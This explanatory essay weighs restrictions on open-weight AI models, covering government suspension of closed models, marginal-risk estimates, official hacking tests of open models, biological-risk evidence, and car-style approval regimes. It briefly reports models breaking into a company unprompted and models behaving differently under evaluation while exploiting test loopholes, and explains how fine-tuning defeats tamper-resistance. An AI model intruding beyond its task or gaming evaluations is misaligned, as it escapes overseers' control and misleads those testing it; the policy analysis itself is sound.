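Hospitals, banks and ministries often hold information that they may not want, or be allowed, to send to another company. A closed provider can promise confidentiality, but its customers have to trust the promise. AI Frontiers calls such promises "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical protection of running a model on one's own machines.

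Safeguards on closed models can reduce privacy. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic admits that this has "real costs for us with customers". A clinic with strict confidentiality rules might have to choose a different model, however secure Anthropic's storage is.

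Customers of a closed model can also lose access to it suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide. Any business that had built a product on Fable had to manage without it until then. Foreign governments have particular reason to consider this risk, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals.

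Opponents of restriction can also cite the order as an example of how officials might use a power to restrict models. Anthropic, an interested party, said the government had given no specific details of its concern and had apparently acted because of a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models if a law sets out a fair and transparent process, but it did not think this order met that standard. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards open models as protection against government interference with access to information.

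Supporters of restriction will see the same episode differently, because they want to keep the ability to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. Independence also costs money. A hospital that runs a large model itself needs expensive hardware and people who can maintain it. If it rents the hardware, its data again leave its premises, although it can choose which company hosts them.

Most of this work doesn't require the most capable model. Under a rule that covered only a few frontier systems, a hospital could still use an open model to summarise medical notes, and people could still use one to work with private documents on their own computers. The argument from control is therefore a strong one against broad restrictions but much weaker against narrow ones. Some users, such as security teams and defence ministries, are exceptions, because their work may need the best model available and they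 are among the least able to send their data elsewhere.

### Permission by default, or precaution

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that when governments are unsure whether a powerful open model is dangerous, they should permit it by default and restrict it only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. On this view, officials should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and how confident anyone can be in those estimates. The essay compares open models to speech, electricity and the web, which governments don't restrict without specific evidence of harm.

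The default matters because uncertainty affects open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer facing a vague rule or unclear liability can monitor its users and change the model later. An open developer has to predict, before publishing the model, what strangers will do with it. Vague rules could therefore discourage open release even without a formal ban.

Drupal's founder, who describes himself as firmly on the side of open weights, proposes on dri.es that a government should block a release only with clear evidence both that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or comparable damage to society, which excludes ordinary fraud. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he believed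 that one eventually would.

The alternative is precaution. The argument for it is that a government can later allow a harmless model it wrongly delayed, but it can't get back the weights of a dangerous model it wrongly allowed.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that delaying a model for a year costs its users $500 million, as much as the licence in the earlier example. If the model is dangerous, publishing it now will cause $100 billion of harm, but a year of testing would reveal the danger in time. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5 per cent:

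0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million.

If the chance of harm is 2 per cent, the expected harm from immediate publication is $2 billion, four times the cost of waiting. On these numbers, waiting is the better choice. But a government that insisted on confident evidence of danger would allow the release, because a 2 per cent chance does not amount to such evidence.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it achieves. If a year of testing had only a one in ten chance of revealing the danger, waiting would make sense only if the chance of disaster were above 5 per cent, and at 2 per cent the government should allow publication. If another developer were about to release an equivalent model, the delay would achieve almost nothing. Precaution could also justify delaying any new model, because every one has some small chance of being disastrous. And a delay isn't fully reversible for everyone,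 since a start-up could go bankrupt while waiting for permission.

The default also depends on evidence that goes out of date. In August 2025, AI Frontiers could say that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into another company without anyone telling them to. The default might still be right, but whoever applies it has to keep checking what new models can do.

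The two positions are fairly close in practice. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a requirement that frontier developers have outsiders evaluate a model before release, share the findings with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. Amodei also wants mandatory testing. They would disagree about what to do when the tests were inconclusive. Allowing release is the better default for harms such as fraud, which society can observe and correct. But demanding near-certainty before even a short delay makes little sense for a model that might plausibly enable mass killing.

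### Regulating uses instead of models

Another way to avoid restricting publication is to regulate what people do with models. Drupal's founder would make each party responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, hosting sites for showing where a file came from and that nobody had tampered with it, companies for what the products they build may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He once favoured something like drug approval for software but changed his mind, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that. He now prefers to compare models with cars, where separate rules apply to manufacturers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

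Regulating how a model is used, instead of the model itself, deals well with accidents. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the surrounding software has permission to carry it out. Rules requiring limited permissions, activity logs or human approval can therefore prevent a lot of damage, and they can be stricter for a hospital than for a video game.

This approach doesn't stop users who ignore the law. Someone planning an attack can download the weights, write the surrounding software and leave out every required control. The state can punish that person afterwards, but punishment deters only people who expect to get caught and care about the consequences. It also can't undo the harm if the attack causes a pandemic.

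A better answer is to regulate the businesses that can block an attack. AI Frontiers mentions banks that can block payments, suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons, and security companies that repair vulnerabilities. These defences work whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or no AI. But they work only where someone is in a position to stop the attacker. If a model could help people make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, as Amodei fears, suppliers would have few chances to stop them. A hacker may not need a supplier, so the targets would have to repair their software in time.

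Drupal's founder would let governments block a model's release when rules on products and uses could not prevent a serious danger in time. His approach therefore permits restrictions on models themselves, but only to prevent catastrophic harms that nobody could reliably stop after release.

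## How much risk open release adds

Even Drupal's founder, who favours open weights, would let a government block a model that made catastrophic harm much easier. Whether any real model does this depends on how much its release adds to the existing danger. Researchers have measured that added danger fairly well for hacking but poorly for biological weapons.

### Marginal risk and its blind spot

Marginal risk is the difference a release makes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it by comparison with what people could already use, including closed models and other technologies. In terms of expected harm:

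marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not.

The result is negative if the model helps defenders more than attackers.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) set out a way to judge open models by how much risk they add beyond existing tools. Within a year, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus in favour of this approach. It is better than asking only whether a model can produce dangerous information, since a textbook may contain the same information. But Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

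The risk an open-weight model adds is hard to measure partly because it depends on what the model is compared with. A new open-weight model that hacks as well as a closed model released six months earlier adds no risk when judged against the closed model's raw ability. But an attacker can't use all of that ability if the closed model's developer screens requests and closes accounts. The fair comparison is with what the attacker could otherwise use, including other open models, ordinary hacking tools and closed models whose safeguards sometimes fail. An open-weight model can therefore add risk even if it is less capable than the best models, and it adds more if the safeguards on closed models work well.

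The method also has a blind spot. As Tse and colleagues warn, small increases across successive releases can compound into a large one, even when each release looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5 per cent, a risk that started at 100 ends at about 163:

100 × 1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 163.

The total has risen by 63 per cent, although each of the ten developers can truthfully say its model made little difference. This calculation assumes that every model gives attackers something new. That would be false if the ten models were equally capable, because an attacker would need only one of them.

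The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer controls only its own model, so it can reasonably ask what that model adds to everyone else's. A legislature making a rule for all developers is deciding about all ten releases together, so its figure is 63 per cent, which may justify concern even if each model adds little. If its law covers only some developers, the figure lies in between.

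Tse and colleagues suggest the heaviest checks for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and light checks for models well below them. This is practical, but checks tied only to the frontier would loosen over time as closed models improve. A model well below the frontier in 2027 may be more capable than any model was in 2025. The framework partly guards against this by suspending the release of any model that crosses fixed "red lines", and by having developers review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the threshold for release.

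### How far open models trail closed ones

Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the earlier closed model that did about as well as the open one and count the months between their releases.

The research institute Epoch AI combines different tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

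The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience. It also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Overall, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

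The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested both models. In an April 2026 evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 comparison of hacking ability that covers the newer GLM-5.3.

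| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best at the time | General capability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
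| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Attack on a simulated network | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

AISI's headline range makes DeepSeek's model look slightly better than it is. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking in its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

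Differences of a month or two between these estimates mean little. Epoch AI scores the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. An average over several models is steadier than a single score, but it is still approximate.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 partly support this. Z.AI described the model as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61, a gap of 19 points. The gap was 12 points on a well-known public programming test, where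 they scored 75 and 87. The LessWrong analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, and a badly run copy makes the model look worse than it is. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers.

A lag of four to eight months is therefore a reasonable summary, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same range from external data. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI saw it narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and slightly higher later.

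### What the official tests of Kimi K3 found

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI published the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

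The evaluators also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets points for each stage it completes in turning a vulnerability into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which attackers can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41.

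In these results, K3 was far behind the best closed models, but it was also the most capable hacking model that anyone could download. Its lead among downloadable models matters more for marginal risk, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, while the American models did so well only because the evaluators had switched off some of their safeguards. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success against a well-run company would be considerably harder.

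Price affects the risk too. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help when a model sometimes succeeds, as K3 did, but not when it gets stuck at the same step every time.

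### What a few months' delay is worth

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

How much this helps depends on how long the repairs take. With a lag of five months, a company that needs three months to fix the weaknesses a new model reveals will finish in time. A company that needs nine months will face a downloadable model four months before its repairs are done. If the lag stays the same, defenders get the same five months for each new ability, so the slower company will be late again with the next model.

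Some defenders get no time to prepare because they can't use the best closed model. A small town's IT department, for example, probably learns of such a model from the news. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. This kept the model from attackers, but also from the many organisations that Anthropic didn't select for access.

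The lag between closed and open models may also change. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Epoch AI estimates that its hacking ability matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which would be before the April jumps.

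Yet GLM-5.3 was already dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the browser's code, so a security fix can become public before users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A model can do this while half a year behind the frontier, so how far a model trails is a poor guide to whether it is harmless.

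### Evidence on biological weapons

OpenAI ran the best-known test of an open-weight model's biological risk before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The company trained the model for biological and cyber misuse to find out what a well-resourced attacker might get from it, and compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add some biological capability, but released it anyway.

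The decision is easy to defend on marginal risk, since comparable models were already public. It also shows the blind spot, because several developers had brought open models close to expert level on this test, though none had added much to the others. Few developers have made the marginal-risk comparison. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of deliberately altered versions before release.

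Answering questions is also different from doing laboratory work. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five.

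This is the most direct evidence available, and it is reassuring, but so few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. A rough calculation from the two percentages gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference in success rate from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to about 6 points higher. An increase of 6 points would have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have some training, who are closer to being able to make a weapon and might gain more from good advice.

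The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones are better. AISI reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's tests no longer gave it a clear answer, and its statement doesn't show that the model could provide such help.

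Official tests of the recent Chinese models add little evidence on this point. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct.

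Better evidence will be hard to get in time. The results of the novice trial came out more than half a year after the models it tested. Open models take about that long to catch up with closed ones. If researchers start such a trial when a closed model is released, people may be able to download an equally capable open model before the results come out.

### Making open weights safer

Developers could reduce the added risk if they could publish models that strangers can't easily make dangerous. Casper and colleagues survey attempts to do this, which have had mixed results so far.

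The most promising safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In experiments by O'Brien and others in 2025, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and the models withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. It also removed many harmless documents, but Tse and colleagues say that the filtered models lost nothing on unrelated tasks.

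OpenAI's researchers found that one version of filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but developers rarely publish enough of them for outsiders to tell. Filtering seems to work when a developer removes a whole field of science from the training data, but it has done worse with narrow topics and with general habits such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because people learn to attack and defend computers from much the same material.

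In the same 2025 experiments, a filtered model that knew nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a textbook or scientific paper. An attacker using such a model has to find the right documents, which an expert can do better than a novice. Nobody has yet properly tested whether a model that knows the field is much better at finding them.

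To make a finished model tamper-resistant, the developer trains it further so that later fine-tuning won't easily restore the dangerous behaviour. Researchers often report that their methods survive thousands of steps of attack. When other teams have tried to break these methods, the best have survived several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many have failed within dozens. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Unlearning, a related technique, is meant to erase particular knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that it has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and that a very small amount of unrelated fine-tuning can bring it back.

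Even thousands of training steps may be a weak barrier because, as Casper and colleagues point out, they can take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The computation is therefore unlikely to stop anyone, and the main obstacle, if there is one, is getting suitable training material. This favours filtering over tamper resistance, because an attacker has to supply the knowledge missing from a filtered model but only has to uncover what a tamper-resistant model still contains.

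In modular training, a newer approach, the developer steers selected capabilities into separate parts of the model during training and leaves those parts out of the published version. Anthropic developed one such method with the company AE Studio, and Dario Amodei mentions it as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Unlike filtering, it would let the developer keep the complete model for vetted biologists or security teams. Tse and colleagues write that researchers have so far shown it to work only at small scale, and it will need the same hostile testing that exposed the weaknesses of tamper resistance.

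Other schemes would keep part of the model on the developer's server, tie the model to approved hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. Users couldn't run the whole model independently, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Encryption is also far from practical, because existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Developers can still publish filters alongside the weights, to help people who build products on a model avoid accidents.

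For now, a cautious evaluator should assume that a capable team can recover whatever an open-weight model has learned. But serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from these models to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. This barrier weakens if such a group publishes its altered version and a hosting company runs it for others.

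### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

The industry letter's signatories expect wide access to help defenders more than attackers, but Amodei doubts it. Whether it does depends on the field, because defenders can respond far faster in some fields than in others.

The best-documented harm from open weights is sexual abuse imagery. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. Nobody can block such use on a private computer, and it is hard to see how wide access to the same generators protects the victims. Hosting sites can delete the modified versions, but they struggle to find them all because there are so many models to check.

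The balance between attackers and defenders depends on who maintains the software. A fix for a modern browser can reach most computers within days, but old hospital equipment may never get one. Zhang explains that attackers have some general advantages. They need only one weakness, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Unreliable AI is also a bigger problem for defenders, since an attacker can tolerate a failed attempt but a company can't risk running an unreliable system on its own network. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

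The outlook could improve in the long term, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and programmers can use AI to check new code before anyone attacks it. If AI gets good enough at this, attackers will have fewer flaws left to find. The Firefox result shows that, in the meantime, developers who publish their repairs need to get updates to users much faster, because a downloadable model can now work out the flaw from the repair.

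Most of these benefits come from defenders having good AI, which doesn't always require open weights. A security team can use a closed model to examine its own code. Open weights help when the closed model refuses the work, as it did for Hugging Face, or when the team can't send its data outside the organisation. New abilities also appear first in closed models, so defenders probably do best if they get each ability that way some months before it is available in open models. The current lag between closed and open models produces roughly this sequence, but by accident, and nobody has ensured that the lag lasts long enough.

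Biology leaves defenders much less time. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, to support his warning about slow defences. AI could shorten vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. Publishing the model's weights would do little to speed up those steps.

Attackers also have to work in the physical world, as the novices in the laboratory trial found. This obstacle is perhaps the main reason AI has not yet made biological attacks common. But an attacker has to overcome it only once, and a contagious virus then spreads without further help. The most useful defences are therefore those already in place when the attack begins. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen each requested sequence.

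## Testing models as vehicles are tested for roadworthiness

Comparisons with car rules became part of the dispute over AI in August 2026. Dario Amodei had written on X that he favoured "rules of the road" that would leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. David Sacks replied that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles, the American state office that licenses drivers and registers cars, is notorious for its queues. Sacks predicted long waits for testing and approval that would handicap the United States against China. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, answered that most people support licensing drivers and periodically inspecting vehicles. He added that safety rules had not ended competition among carmakers, or among San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants.

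Neither man's comparison quite fits the proposal they were arguing about. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the government block any frontier model that fails independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). That is closer to the approval of a new car design, which happens once, before anyone can buy the car, than to the work of a DMV, which deals with millions of people and their cars individually. Licensing drivers is a separate matter because it controls people rather than machines.

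### Four rules for vehicles

New vehicles need type approval before they can be sold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* sets the requirements. According to EUbusiness, the maker provides about a dozen or more pre-production cars that match the final product, and if they meet the requirements, a national authority issues a certificate that allows sale throughout the EU. Each car then comes with the maker's certificate that it conforms to the approved type. Britain also requires such a certificate, or an approval for the individual car, before a new car can be registered. The AI counterpart is an independent test before release, with an authority that can refuse permission.

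Under the US system of self-certification, a carmaker declares that its cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without waiting for official approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards, investigates possible defects and can resort to recalls, according to *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. An AI developer that tests its own model and then decides whether to release it does something similar, but no comparable federal standard defines a pass.

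Regular inspections check for wear and neglect. In Britain, most cars need an MOT test every year once they are three years old, and the tester checks parts such as the brakes, tyres and lights. The AI equivalent would be to retest a model after someone has modified it.

A recall deals with faults found after cars are sold. The maker contacts the owners and repairs the cars. The equivalent for an AI model is to withdraw it or replace it with a corrected version.

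### Approval before release

Vehicle-style testing applies best to open-weight models before release, because the developer still controls every copy. An authority can examine the model, require changes or refuse permission to release it without having to trace people who have downloaded it.

Models are easier to check than cars in one respect, because unaltered copies of a weights file are identical. Two cars of the same type can differ because of a bad weld or a cheaper part, so the recitals to the European Union's (2018) regulation call for periodic audits of how makers control their production. With a model, anyone can compute a short digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compare it with the hash of the version that passed, so one approval can cover every unaltered copy. If the hashes differ, the file has changed, but the comparison can't show whether the change is dangerous.

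Checks after approval matter more for closed models than for open ones, since a developer can change what runs on its servers without publishing anything. European car regulators learned the value of such checks after some manufacturers broke the rules. EUbusiness describes the old system of checking cars already on the market as virtually non-existent. Each EU country now has to test a minimum number of vehicles, though the numbers can be small. VDA, the German car industry's association, reports that Germany's authority planned to inspect 70 vehicles a year, rising later to 200.

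Sacks's worry about queues is reasonable, but whether they form depends on how many models need a test and how many the testers can handle. Suppose an office can test two models a month and developers submit three. The backlog grows by one model a month, so after a year a new applicant waits six months behind 12 others. If the law exempts most models and only one a month needs a test, no lasting queue forms. Unlike a DMV, an AI regulator could limit demand in this way, provided that the law sets a sensible threshold for testing and the office has enough skilled staff.

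Sacks's worry about China is harder to assess. In June 2026 he had warned against "an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines, and said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). A month of testing would delay a model's release by a month, and the developer would lose a month's income from it. But the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime, so the lead in research would shrink by less than a month.

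Kahn points out that some Chinese AI rules, such as those on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content, are stricter than American ones. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, writes that since 2023 China has required all public-facing generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register before deployment. This weakens Sacks's claim that China would not accept such constraints. However, the institute presents the Chinese system as a warning, because officials designed registration as a light requirement but then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. An American law that let officials refuse permission only for listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would leave less room for this, though officials could still stretch the definitions.

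Self-certification suits open-weight models less well than closed ones. The US government can let carmakers certify their own cars partly because it can have faulty cars recalled and repaired later. Open weights can't be recalled after release, so testing has to catch beforehand the kind of faults that a recall would fix in a car. This is a good reason to ask for more independent testing of a very capable open-weight model than of an equally capable closed one, even if the two developers are equally honest.

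That test would also be harder than a car's. An approval authority examines a car as the maker will sell it and needn't consider how a mechanic could modify it. Tse and colleagues want evaluators of open-weight models to consider everything anyone could do to the weights, including fine-tuning them, merging them with another model's and removing parts of the network. Auditors need full access to the model's internals for this.

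A more basic difference is that vehicle rules mostly deal with faults, whereas a model that finds software vulnerabilities is working properly. Better brakes make a car safer for everyone, but the ability that makes the model useful to a security team also makes it useful to a criminal. The model could fail a test because it works well, and the developer could fix this only by removing the ability. The comparison with cars is closer for accidents that nearly every user would want to prevent, such as the one involving Meta's Muse Spark.

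### What the tests can measure

Vehicle inspectors check for known faults against settled standards. NHTSA's inspection standard, for example, requires tyre tread to be at least 2/32 of an inch (about 1.6 millimetres) deep and describes how to measure it. Two inspectors with the same gauge should get the same result. Engineers also understand why a worn tyre is dangerous on a wet road.

AI evaluators have nothing as dependable as a tread gauge. One problem is chance. If Kimi K3's true success rate in the official network attack is one in ten, as its single success suggested, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing no success at all:

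0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35.

More attempts reduce this error, but they take time and money. A tester can also underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions or tools. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on what it could do in the worst case. Testers get closer to the true limit by altering the model, but a later attacker may still find a better method.

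Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish between the two and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Investigators could catch this deliberate cheating by measuring exhaust on the open road. But a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and evaluators can't easily observe how people use a downloaded copy.

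Even a reliable score may not measure the danger itself. A tester can count how many biology questions a model answers correctly, but the laboratory trial with novices showed that good answers don't necessarily help people do the work. A model's score is a much weaker guide to real harm than a bald tyre is to the risk of a skid.

Vehicle inspectors also struggle with new technology. Some state officials told GAO that they didn't know whether or how to inspect tyre-pressure monitors, which federal rules required in new cars. States set different pass criteria or left such equipment out of the inspection. Almost everything an evaluator examines in a frontier model is at least as new as those monitors were.

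These weaknesses make passes less reliable than failures. If evaluators watch a model write working attacks on current software, they know it can. If they see nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, or they may have missed something. An authority can therefore reasonably refuse permission after a clear failure, but it shouldn't treat a pass as a guarantee of safety.

The quality of the testers matters too. Licensed private businesses carry out the inspections in every US state that has them except Delaware. Officials in 11 of the 15 states that GAO interviewed said supervising the programme was a challenge. The EU has also tightened its competence rules for the organisations that test cars for approval. An AI law that relied on private evaluators would need similar supervision, especially if developers chose and paid their own testers.

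### Inspection and recall after the download

Cars need repeated inspections because parts such as brake pads and tyres wear out, whereas a model's weights don't change unless someone alters them. Every unaltered copy is also identical, so an evaluator can download one and learn about all of them, which makes inspecting a published model easier than inspecting millions of cars. Repeating the inspection can still be worthwhile, because better tools may allow an old model to do things that nobody managed when it was new. However, the authority can do very little about a bad result.

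Altered models need new tests, and a rule can get some people to carry them out. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, tools or method of release. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes its provider, the law's term for the party responsible for a model. Testing an altered model resembles the individual approval that a one-off car needs. A company that openly sells its altered model can be held to such a rule, but someone who removes a model's refusals at home won't submit the result for testing.

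A state can enforce car inspections because it keeps a register of owners, every car has a number plate, and drivers have to use public roads, where the police can stop them. Even so, between 5 and 8 per cent of vehicles involved in fatal crashes in Spain lacked a proper inspection, according to *Compliance, practices, and attitudes towards VTIs (Vehicle Technical Inspections) in Spain*. A downloaded model has no register of owners or number plate, and its user can run it privately for years on a computer without an internet connection.

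Researchers have developed two methods that work something like a number plate. A developer can hide a watermark in a model's weights, and an investigator can sometimes work out which original model an altered version came from. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that they still make anonymous misuse harder. The methods are most useful after a crime, if investigators have found a copy of the model, but an inspector can't use them to find the other copies.

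The closest equivalent to a public road is a hosting site or a cloud firm. An authority could require firms that run the largest models for others to use versions that have passed, and could check them without warning. Van Matre and Overstreet (1982), in *Motor Vehicle Inspection and Accident Mortality*, compared US states and found that random inspection of cars appeared to reduce death rates more than periodic inspection did, although they considered the result tentative. For AI, such checks would miss anyone who owns enough processors or rents them from a firm abroad. They would also miss models run locally, which is one reason to consider exempting those models.

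Recalling an open-weight model fails for a similar reason. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was faster and more complete than any car recall, but it was possible only because both models were closed. If officials discover a serious danger in an open-weight model after release, Tse and colleagues expect the response to shift to the wider ecosystem. Software companies, for example, can fix their products faster. Car recalls also work largely because owners want safe brakes, and people who keep a model for its dangerous abilities have no similar reason to cooperate.

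### Whether vehicle inspections prevent crashes

The evidence that vehicle inspections prevent crashes is weak. Kahn assumes in his reply that they are worthwhile, and he may be right that most people support them.

*Effect of Periodic Vehicle Inspection on Road Crashes and Injuries* (Martín-delosReyes, Lardelli-Claret and colleagues, 2021) screened 5,065 publications and found only six studies that met its standards. It excluded comparisons between whole states or countries as weak evidence of cause. Two American studies do compare states. *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) examined what happened when New Jersey ended its safety inspections in 2010, and *The impact of periodic passenger vehicle safety inspection programs on roadway fatalities* (Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues, 2022) used 44 years of nationwide data.

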